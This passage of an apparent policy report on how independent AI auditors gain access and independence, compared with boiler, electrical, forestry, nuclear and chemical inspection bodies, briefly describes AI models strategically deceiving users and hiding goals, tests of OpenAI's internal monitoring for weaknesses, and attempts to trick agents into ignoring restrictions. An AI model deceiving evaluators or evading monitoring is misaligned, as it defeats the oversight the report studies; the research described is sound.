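Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. As Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out, a company that had punished staff for raising safety concerns would have strong reasons not to admit it, and employees who had leaked secrets would have good reasons to deny it. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of OpenAI, accepts that the company may have legal or ethical reasons for withholding details.

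Whichever account is true, employees who don't know which contacts could get them fired will avoid outsiders, which is a problem for evaluators. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee arguing that the company cannot ensure AI safety alone, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They asked it to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI's research leadership said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

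The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. Two weeks later, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. This is only mildly reassuring, because the organizations may have arranged the work before the dismissals, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

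Since then, OpenAI has adopted at least one clear rule, which limits Apollo's conversations with employees under OpenAI's November programme. In October, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model designs. Anthropic's rule is probably safer for an employee who wants to help, because it permits everything not listed as an exception.

### Do personal ties make insiders less independent?

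People from inside AI companies know where to look, and may also have a better idea of how a company could fool an auditor. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. But founders tend to start with what they know. Barnes agreed with AXRP's interviewer that it is easier to test whether a model can do AI research than whether it can do dangerous work in another field, because the same experts understand both the task and the model. She also thought AI research abilities were among the most urgent to test.

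Insider founders can also recruit former colleagues. Barnes has written that METR has to compete with frontier developers for staff because it needs people who might otherwise work there. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that METR can work on whatever matters most, whereas safety teams inside a company are always rushing to finish their tests before a release. An evaluator who came from a developer may hope to go back one day, and selling their shares in the company does not remove that conflict of interest.

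Barnes still owned OpenAI equity when she began the evaluation work at ARC in 2022. She sold it in 2023 and had pledged to give 80 per cent of it to charity. When she left OpenAI, she had also signed an agreement not to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. She told AXRP that she had understood this to allow true and reasonable criticism and had largely forgotten about it. In her view, the non-disclosure agreements restricted her far more. She may well be right, but readers of the project's early statements could not judge for themselves because they did not know about the agreement.

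An evaluator that refuses money from developers can still have financial links to them. Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, naming Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. METR also lists Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, among its supporters, and Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient Giving, which supports AVERI. This doesn't show that a donor has influenced a finding. Rich people who worry about AI have tended to fund both Anthropic, which promised to be careful, and the organisations that check such promises. An evaluator that avoided all of these donors would have far fewer sources of funding.

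Friendships with a company's staff do not always bias an investigator in its favour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning, with co-authors from several developers, and Greenblatt was campaigning for the same cause. Greenblatt had publicly called for an investigation of the Hugging Face incident before METR hired him to work on it, and he has since joined METR's staff. His ties were to OpenAI's safety researchers, who often disagreed with its management. OpenAI could reasonably worry that such an investigator was too critical, while the public might worry that he was too close to the company to be critical enough. A conflict-of-interest policy that covers only money would not address either concern.

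Evaluators have published different rules for working with AI companies. METR says that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports on companies. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR also says that it sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what. These limits should make developers more willing to share secrets, but they don't make METR more independent of those developers. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. METR can refuse companies' money because donors support it, but a field with many more evaluators might struggle to find enough donors.

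Brundage told Kahn that an audit team could make up for the shortage of independent experts by combining people from an accounting firm, a security testing firm, a safety nonprofit and a university. Members of such a team would be less likely to all have the same friends or the same view of the industry. AVERI's own ties are also less worrying than an auditor's would be, because it does not decide whether any company passes, though they could still influence the criteria it proposes.

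Barnes told AXRP that nobody should treat METR as a watchdog until evaluators had guaranteed access and permission to disclose something about their results. In 2024, she compared its staff to people who measure the air quality in a chicken barn, as opposed to campaigners who write angry letters or film undercover. METR has since published pre-release evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models and reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so it can now say more in public, but it still has no legal right of access if a company refuses.

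## Founders from outside the industry

Barnes and Brundage knew people at the companies they wanted checked. Outsiders such as insurers, funders, academics and campaign groups usually have fewer contacts there and no more legal authority. In older industries, outsiders won companies' cooperation through something the companies needed, usually insurance or customers.

### Insurers and exposed owners

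In January 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, killing one man and injuring several others. The boiler had too little water, too much pressure and a history of poor maintenance. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that a qualified technician could have spotted these problems. However, regular inspections were not yet common.

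On 6 January 1866, 22 Baden entrepreneurs founded a society in Mannheim to inspect and insure steam boilers, according to the website Meile der Innovationen. They modeled it on England's Manchester Steam Users Association, which TÜV NORD describes as the world's first technical inspection association. The Mannheim society became the first TÜV (German initials for "technical inspection association") and grew into today's TÜV SÜD.

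The founders used boilers in their businesses. They had a reason to want honest inspections, because an explosion could destroy their own premises, and they could give an inspector complete access without asking anyone's permission. Because the society also planned to insure boilers, each member had some reason to want strict inspections of the other members' boilers too.

Baden's government supported the idea of the Mannheim society, although TÜV SÜD's anniversary book (2015) credits the founders with deciding not to wait for the state. The society did so well that the authorities gave up state inspections, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*. Boiler operators and shipping companies in Hamburg started a second association in 1869.

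TÜV inspectors now also work for clients who bear little of the risk that people nearby face. DW's *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained* reports that a dam holding mining waste collapsed in Brazil in 2019, killing hundreds of people, soon after TÜV SÜD had inspected it. The mine's owner had hired the inspectors, and the people who lived and worked below the dam had no say in the choice.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-testing body, began with insurers. The Chicago World's Fair of 1893 used about 160,000 electric bulbs when nobody could assure the public that such devices were safe. Insurers brought in William Merrill, an electrical inspector, to deal with problems there. He then opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station, with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional organisations of fire insurers, according to UL Research Institutes'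 *Our History*. On 24 March 1894, he ran his first test, on an asbestos paper that its manufacturer claimed would not burn.

Merrill could not require manufacturers to submit products, but the insurers who funded his laboratory decided which buildings to cover and what to charge. If they treated untested wiring as a fire risk, builders had a reason to buy tested products and manufacturers had a reason to send Merrill samples. The insurers also paid for fire damage, so lenient testing would have cost them money. By 1914, Merrill was describing a new and enlarged plant to the National Fire Protection Association, in an address that Schulte reprints in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*.

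A laboratory that tests samples has to trust that the samples resemble what the manufacturer sells. In 1980, Reliance Electric disclosed that Federal Pacific Electric, a circuit breaker maker it had recently acquired, had used deceptive practices to obtain many of its UL listings. Volkswagen later cheated on emissions tests in a similar way.

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to repeat UL's success, this time with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes its three founders. Rune Kvist had been Anthropic's first product and sales hire, Brandon Wang had founded a consumer underwriting business, and Rajiv Dattani had led insurance work at the consulting firm McKinsey before becoming METR's chief operating officer. Two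 of the three therefore came from AI organisations, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann was among the investors. The founders hope, however, to apply pressure from outside the industry, through the price of insurance.

AIUC wrote a standard called AIUC-1, which has more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and data protection. To earn a certificate, a company's agent goes through about 5,000 simulated problems, including attempts to trick it into ignoring its restrictions or leaking private data. AI runs and analyses the tests, and people make the final check, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. AIUC repeats the tests at least quarterly. Kvist expects safer agents to get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less if their cars have airbags.

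The first insurance policy based on the standard took effect about seven months after the launch. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, had passed the tests and that "leading insurers" would cover harm such as an agent giving a customer wrong information.

Insurers do not yet appear to require AIUC-1 for ordinary business cover. They offer an extra policy to companies that have the certificate, which gives companies much less reason to get certified than a refusal to insure uncertified ones would. Merrill's backers already insured buildings that faulty wiring could burn down, whereas AIUC is helping to create the insurance market it hopes will support its standard. If more insurers exclude AI harms from their normal policies, companies may come to need the certificate to buy that cover back.

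AIUC also does several jobs that UL's founders divided between the laboratory and the insurers. It writes the standard, authorises the auditors and helps to arrange the insurance. Under its arrangement with its first authorised auditor, Schellman (2026), AIUC also runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects evidence and advises on certification. AIUC could lose both a certification fee and an insurance sale if it fails a customer. If other insurers carry most of the risk, they would also bear most of the losses from a lenient test, so they have reason to compare AIUC's results with the claims they receive. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cautions that the certificate's weight will depend on the scheme's structure and governance, and on whether the market accepts it.

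Insurance is harder to use against the largest risks from frontier models. Insurers can learn from thousands of small mistakes by customer-service agents, but they have little data on catastrophes. Koivula and Tlaie note that the potential harms from general-purpose AI are systemic and global, unlike most car accidents. They argue that premiums will give developers the right incentives only if the law makes developers liable for the damage.

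### Campaigners and buyers

In the late 1980s, environmental groups called for boycotts of tropical timber to slow the destruction of rainforests. Some also asked governments to require labels showing which wood came from well-managed forests. *Institutional Emergence in an Era of Globalization* (Bartley 2007) describes how these requests to governments failed. Timber-exporting countries resisted a labelling proposal at the International Tropical Timber Organization. Austria passed a labelling law in 1992 but backed down when Malaysia and Indonesia objected that it broke trade rules. The Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that year produced only non-binding principles on forests.

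The World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF) and other campaigners, along with some timber traders and retailers, founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. The FSC writes forestry standards and oversees the auditors who check forests against them. Wood from forests that pass can carry its label. Its members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers of equal weight, so timber companies cannot outvote everybody else.

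Bartley argues that campaigners and sympathetic governments turned to private certification largely because trade rules and diplomatic deadlock had blocked public regulation. Austria, for example, later helped fund the FSC. In his view, explaining the FSC as a way for companies to protect a shared reputation leaves out these politics.

Forest owners had little reason to pay for an audit until retailers wanted certified wood. In Britain, WWF recruited companies that promised to buy it, including the home improvement chain B&Q. In the United States, the Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Home Depot for about two years. The retailer then announced in 1999, six years after the FSC was founded, that it would favour certified wood.

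The American timber industry already had a rival scheme. The American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's trade association, had launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s and required its members to take part. Companies at first reported on their own compliance, and the SFI later added optional outside audits. European forest owners launched another alternative, PEFC, in 1999. It now covers more forest than the FSC and recognises the SFI's certificates.

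*Governing Through Markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) compares the progress of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in British Columbia, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden. Companies were more likely to accept the FSC if they depended on foreign customers who asked for it, as in British Columbia. American companies sold mostly at home and had a strong trade association, so they could more easily support a scheme of their own. The FSC could have attracted more forest owners by relaxing its rules, but it would have risked losing the environmental groups whose approval made its label valuable.

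Competition from the FSC probably made the SFI stricter, since the SFI later added a more independent board and outside audits. But the SFI also gave companies a way to satisfy customers without meeting the FSC's requirements, and few shoppers can tell the labels apart. The campaign began in the tropics, but most of the forest the FSC certifies is elsewhere. Greenpeace International, an early supporter, left the FSC in 2018 because it thought the FSC was failing to protect forests consistently.

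Companies that sell AI agents face more pressure from buyers than frontier developers do, and this may be helping AIUC-1 more than insurance is. No campaign appears to have persuaded large customers to buy only from audited frontier developers. Fieldguide (2026), which sells agents to accounting firms, announced in May that Schellman had audited its agents, and told customers that the certificate met the standards of corporate security, legal and procurement teams. The accounting firm KPMG also has a certificate. In October, the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

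AIUC has also brought possible buyers into its consortium, which had more than 60 corporate security leaders in February 2026 and has more than 250, according to a KPMG announcement. People who helped develop a standard are presumably more likely to ask suppliers to meet it.

ElevenLabs, Fieldguide and KPMG are not frontier developers. A bank can demand a certificate for a customer-service agent because many companies want to sell it an agent. It has less leverage over frontier developers because there are far fewer alternatives to the models these agents run on. If buyers started asking frontier developers to meet an outside standard, perhaps one based on AVERI's work, the developers could respond as the timber industry did and write their own standard.

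### Philanthropists and researchers

Philanthropists can fund a body before anyone wants to buy its services. Bartley argues in *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007) that American foundations did much to build forest certification by coordinating their grants to the groups involved. But a grant does not make a company cooperate, so a research group also needs a way to be useful or hard to ignore.

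Apollo Research began in London in May 2023 with a team of eight led by Marius Hobbhahn. They wanted to test whether AI models strategically deceive people by appearing to share their developers' aims while hiding different ones. In its founding announcement, Apollo said its research could be useful even if no developer let it audit a leading model. It expected that auditors would eventually need some access to models' inner workings, because sufficiently capable models could fool any test of their behaviour.

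In a funding application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo Research reported early funding of about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and under $200,000 from others. Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume then agreed to give it another $300,000 between them, from budgets they distributed for the grant-making site Manifund. Both worked at Anthropic, and Hubinger had mentored Hobbhahn, so an organisation founded by outsiders had links to a frontier developer within months.

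Hubinger was enthusiastic about the plan but warned that a small group might struggle to get access to the best models. He also worried that Apollo might attract researchers who could otherwise do safety work inside a large developer, where access was easier. Apollo had trouble raising enough money to hire, partly because several donors held back, expecting others to fill the gap or give more. Free riding among donors can therefore limit a nonprofit that needs several of them, even if no developer has to contribute.

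Apollo first attracted wide attention without special access. For the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it showed that GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use, would sometimes deceive its users under pressure. The UK AI Safety Institute later hired Apollo to help build tests for deception. *The First Year Of Apollo Research* (Apollo Research, 2024) reports that in its first year Apollo also looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt a model, before OpenAI released it.

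By December 2024, Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) also describes work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and new partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. Apollo thus took no more than a year to get limited access to an unreleased product, and about 18 months to test a leading model. Its influence came mainly from expertise that few others had and results that interested governments and journalists, but any developer could still have refused to work with it.

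Money remained a problem after access improved. Apollo's leaders spent far more time on fundraising than they expected, and some promising candidates took industry jobs because Apollo could not make firm offers quickly enough or pay the salaries they expected. After 18 months, Apollo was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year.

In 2023, Apollo said that philanthropic or public money would ideally cover all its costs, because selling audits could create bad incentives. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investors' money but has a public purpose in its legal charter. It said demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents that write code.

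Apollo reserved a seat on its board, and another if the board grows, for directors who are allowed to put its mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised Apollo since 2024. This gives the mission some protection, but Apollo also plans to sell its monitoring tools first to the companies leading in developing or using AI agents, so it could end up evaluating its own customers.

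Koivula and Tlaie suggest that frontier companies put 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate that a top company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. This would prevent developers from choosing friendly assessors, but several developers would first have to agree to contribute.

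### Campaigning for a law

Andrew Freedman coordinated Colorado's legalisation of cannabis before he moved into AI. He now leads Fathom, a nonprofit that wants legislators to give AI developers a reason to seek outside checks. Fathom promotes independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that a government would license or recognise.

Fathom's proposal resembles one that Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They suggested that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Fathom has favoured a voluntary version, in which developers that pass the checks get some legal protection if somebody later sues them over harm.

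Legal protection that only members receive could be a large benefit, but its value depends on how much developers fear being sued. If courts seldom hold them liable, few will pay for verification. If the protection is too broad, people with good claims may lose them. Verifiers competing for business might also be tempted to be lenient with developers, so a government would have to monitor their results and withdraw licences from those that approve dangerous products.

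Fathom, which began in 2024, is asking legislators to rely on verifiers while the field is still small. Such a campaign can take years to affect any company because legislators have to act first, and a Californian bill based on Fathom's approach did not pass in 2025. Germany's boiler inspectors inspected boilers first, and the state came to rely on them after they had proved useful. A law might attract more AI verifiers, but legislators would have little evidence about how good they were.

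### Do outsiders gain independence but lose access?

In the two AI cases that are easiest to compare, the former insider got access sooner. Barnes's project tested GPT-4 less than a year after she left OpenAI, while Apollo took about 18 months to test a comparable model. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since OpenAI was inviting other outside testers when it approached Barnes's team. Apollo's disadvantage was also temporary, since it now has a team working inside OpenAI.

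In the older industries, access depended more on outside pressure than on the founder's background. Merrill didn't need contacts at electrical companies, because insurers gave manufacturers a reason to send him their products. Home Depot's suppliers had a similar reason to admit forest auditors. Apollo has had no insurer or retailer that could penalize companies for refusing it access. It also needs more from the companies than Merrill did. He could learn a lot from a length of wire on his bench, but much of what matters about a frontier model is in the developer's training records, internal systems and staff discussions.

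Outsiders may be more independent at first, but the difference can fade quickly in a small field. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, was on Apollo's founding team before he joined OpenAI. Assessors who have never worked at a developer can still hope for a job at one or come to depend on its contracts. Koivula and Tlaie list both risks.

A body's funders can also change as it succeeds, because more companies want its services and can pay for them. Insurers paid for Merrill's first tests, but manufacturers later paid UL to test their products. Forest owners pay the auditors who certify them under the FSC's rules. A founder who expects this can give real power to people whom lenient checks would harm. UL had insurers who paid for fire damage, and the FSC has environmental groups that can outvote the timber companies if the social chamber supports them. At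 AIUC, the equivalent would be insurers willing to stop recognising a certificate if its holders kept causing expensive claims.

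## Bodies set up by groups of companies

Companies that found a body together can give it money, staff and access from the start, whereas Merrill and Hobbhahn had to get these from other people. But it is difficult for a group of companies to make the body strict with the members that pay for it. American nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers each tried this after a disaster, with very different results.

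### The nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The accident caused no deaths or injuries, but it badly damaged public trust in the whole industry, and utilities cancelled nearly 100 planned or unfinished plants. By October 1979, the utilities had incorporated the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

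The utilities had a financial reason to worry about each other's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, every reactor owner has to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that the owners realized this only after Three Mile Island and set up INPO in response. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of how the industry changed after the accident, Rees writes that the owners also hoped to avoid stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

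Shared liability gave the utilities a reason to found INPO, but a utility could still have benefited from safer plants elsewhere without joining. Insurance largely removed that option. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage to their plants and losses from power interruptions. It requires them to belong to INPO or show that they have equally good oversight from another source, which no utility had tried to do by 2011. Plants with better INPO grades also pay lower premiums. This insurance is a very large member-only benefit. Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has stayed in INPO, according to the institute's own chapter in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

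INPO inspects each nuclear site about once every two years. Around 2010, a typical team had 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying plant data and two weeks on site, where its work included watching operators handle simulated emergencies. It then spent another week or two writing its report and reviewing it with INPO's president.

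Borrowing inspectors from other plants helps with the shortage of independent experts, which AI auditors also face. These inspectors know how a plant works because they run one, and they take what they learn back to their own plants. INPO also matches industry salaries for its permanent staff, which a government agency can seldom do. It now has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of around $110 million, or roughly $5 million per member.

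INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). At an annual conference, its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and tells the whole group every plant's grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown. When investigators of another industry's disaster studied INPO's methods in 2010, it had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants that got a 1.

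This system gets the attention of chief executives, who could otherwise leave safety to their plant managers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, calling the involvement of chief executives "the key to the success of INPO". Morris said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

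### How INPO became stricter

INPO was much weaker at first. People at some plants doubted that its inspectors knew enough, and after about five years it was clear that some members were not acting on its findings. In 1985, senior utility executives reviewed INPO and recommended blunter reports and numerical grades, and INPO adopted both. It also stopped sending each plant's report to the whole industry, because it thought staff would speak more openly if only their own company read the results.

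The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much pressure INPO could put on a plant's owner. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected the plant again, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough to satisfy it. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

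Other utilities concluded that INPO had real power, but more than two years of its private pressure had not fixed Peach Bottom before the NRC closed the plant. Unlike FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, INPO has no legal authority. It can take a complaint to a utility's chief executive, then to the board, and can finally suspend the utility's membership. If it discovers a breach of federal rules that the utility has not reported, it must make sure the NRC learns of it.

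A private body may also make the regulator less vigilant. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The NRC still inspects plants, but it accepts some of INPO's work, such as the accreditation of training programmes, in place of its own.

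The plants improved. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have at full power and had seven automatic shutdowns a year. By 2010, it produced over 91 per cent and usually had no automatic shutdowns, while workers' collective radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level, according to INPO's president at the time. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and utilities earned more from plants that ran without interruption.

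Outsiders have little chance to judge for themselves because INPO keeps its reports confidential. It spent nine years, until 1993, fighting a lawsuit by campaigners who wanted them released. Rees got much of his material from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that has to answer freedom-of-information requests because the federal government owns it. The executives who reviewed INPO in 1985 recommended that it publicly name the best and worst plants, but the industry rejected this recommendation while accepting the others. INPO gives insurers and rival executives good reason to trust its findings, but the public has to rely on the plants' safety record and the NRC.

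### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the American industry adopted it a few years later. Member companies promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, transport and emergency planning.

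The industry's motive was much like the utilities'. In a 1991 speech that Webb quotes in *Voluntary Codes*, Jean Bélanger, president of the Canadian chemical producers' association, said that if a paint company did something wrong, "we will all be tarred by the same brush". Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

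The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. For more than a decade, it let companies report on their own progress and required no outside check. It could in principle expel a company for ignoring the programme's codes, but companies had little reason to fear this. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a study for an Australian research council, identified the programme's collective action problems while it was still fairly new.

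King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which American plants report the harmful chemicals they release. Their sample covered about 1,500 chemical companies, most of which were not members. Because emissions usually vary with a plant's size and products, they compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type, and tracked how the difference changed over time.

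The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but the programme's members improved more slowly than non-members. Lenox said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the study sampled 1,500 chemical companies, and he blamed the members' slower progress on the programme's low costs and lack of enforcement. King and Lenox were testing a theory that companies in such a programme come to share its norms even without punishment. They concluded that opportunism can defeat even strong pressure to conform, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

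The study cannot show what members would have done without Responsible Care. Companies with dirty plants may have been keener to join, a problem that Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses as adverse selection. The emissions data also reveal little about accidents, which the codes were meant to prevent too. But some later estimates that compared similar plants were no more favourable to the programme. In those estimates, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, was 7 to 9 per cent higher relative to that of the other plants.

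Responsible Care seems to have done more for the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the share prices of the others, particularly when the accident was at a member company.

Investors may have been right to worry less, for example if the programme made harsh new laws less likely. But members gained this protection while they were cleaning up more slowly than non-members. A coalition can therefore give its members what they want without making anybody much safer, so companies' willingness to keep paying for a body is poor evidence that it improves safety.

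Campaigners noticed that the chemical industry's openness did not match its promises. For *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998), they asked chemical companies seven basic questions about the substances at their plants, and more than 75 per cent did not answer. The industry was also opposing a law that would have made more of this information public. In the 2000s, the industry's American association began requiring its members to have their management systems independently certified.

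### Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Apple joined as a founding member in January 2017. The founders promised money and research support, and said the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments.

The six companies shared power with outsiders more than most industry groups do. Half the seats on the first full board went to people from outside the companies, including one from the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, one from the MacArthur Foundation, and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. The Partnership grew to more than 100 member organisations, many of them charities, universities and media groups.

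It has mostly produced research and guidance, and its members do not have to let anyone check whether they follow the guidance. In a 2019 report, it warned American courts against relying on software to decide who should be in jail before trial. In 2020, it launched a public database of incidents in which AI had caused harm. In 2023, it published guidelines on AI-generated media and on how developers can release powerful models safely.

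Two departures in 2020 showed that the Partnership could ask little of its members. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join, left after less than two years. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned that October because it had found no sign that the Partnership had changed how its corporate members behaved. Access Now also wanted bans on some uses of facial recognition, which the Partnership was unlikely to demand because its members included companies that sold the technology.

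Access Now was holding the Partnership to a standard its founders had not set. They had offered a place where companies and their critics could discuss good practice, and had never claimed it would police anyone. The Partnership's balanced board let outsiders vote on its reports and budget, but gave them no power over what Amazon or Facebook did with their products. Founders who want to impress sceptics should probably worry less about who sits on the board than about its power over members.

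### Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 (Axios, *New group to represent AI "frontier model" pioneers*, 2023). Five days earlier, all four had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024.

Only companies that build frontier models can join the Forum, and members' representatives make up its board. Like INPO, it therefore has a small membership with similar concerns, but outsiders cannot outvote the members. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the companies' reassurances at the launch were an attempt to avoid regulation by claiming they could regulate themselves. The founders said the Forum would work with governments and support their efforts.

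The Forum has brought rivals together on some practical work. In October 2023, it announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research, financed by its members and several philanthropists. It has also published reports on how to test models for dangerous abilities and how to write a company safety policy. In March 2025, it said its members had agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models, and model abilities that could cause serious harm.

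That agreement is probably the Forum's most valuable achievement, and it resembles one part of what INPO does. When a nuclear plant has a problem that others could learn from, INPO tells all its members without naming the plant. But INPO also sends its own inspectors to visit members, so it does not rely on them to notice and report everything. The Forum has announced no inspections, grades or penalties, so its members learn mainly what the others choose to tell them.

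### MLCommons

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a shared set of speed tests for AI chips that engineers and academics created in 2018. AI chip companies all claimed that their chips were fast, but buyers had no fair way to compare them, and the companies could not solve this problem alone. MLCommons took over the tests when it launched in December 2020 with more than 50 founding members. Its first board had people from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, along with a Harvard professor. Members' fees pay for much of its work.

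Companies that submit MLPerf results must let competitors examine the results before publication. The competitors have the expertise to spot a trick and a reason to look for one, since a false result could cost them sales. MLCommons can reject results that break the rules. This limited form of policing works without a regulator because each member wants the others to be honest.

In December 2024, MLCommons released AILuminate, a benchmark for how safely chatbots respond to ordinary users. It uses about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime, hate and suicide. Developers can practise on half the prompts, but MLCommons keeps the others secret so that nobody can train a model to pass. AI systems judge the answers, and each chatbot gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". Most grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a set of reference models, but it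 is graded "excellent" only if less than 0.1 per cent of its answers are unsafe.

No chatbot in the first round got the top grade, "excellent". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models were graded "very good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o "good". OLMo, a research model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, got the only "poor". MLCommons gave several of its own leading members less than the top grade, which is a point in its favour. But its president, Peter Mattson, worked at Google, whose models it also graded.

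MLCommons could use AILuminate to grade models that were already available to the public, so it didn't need internal access to the companies. This also limits what the grades show. The first version tested single questions and answers, and MLCommons acknowledged that it did not cover longer conversations. A good grade doesn't show whether a model could help with a cyberattack, or whether its developer would notice if it misbehaved during training. A developer with a bad grade may lose some customers, but MLCommons cannot make it change or delay a product.

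### Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026. Its 13 initial members included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the chip designer Arm, and companies that use AI in their products or services, such as Mastercard, Siemens and Schneider Electric. Nemko and Naaia, which help to assess AI systems, and the insurance firm Armilla AI also joined, but Anthropic did not. OPAQUE (2026), which sells technology for keeping data private while AI systems use it, announced in July that it had also joined.

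Appia is writing detailed criteria that assessors can use to check whether an AI system meets existing standards and laws. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company builds the language model, another adapts it to judge job applicants, a contractor connects it to the employer's systems, and the employer's staff choose the settings. If a rejected applicant asks who was responsible for the decision, each company can blame the others.

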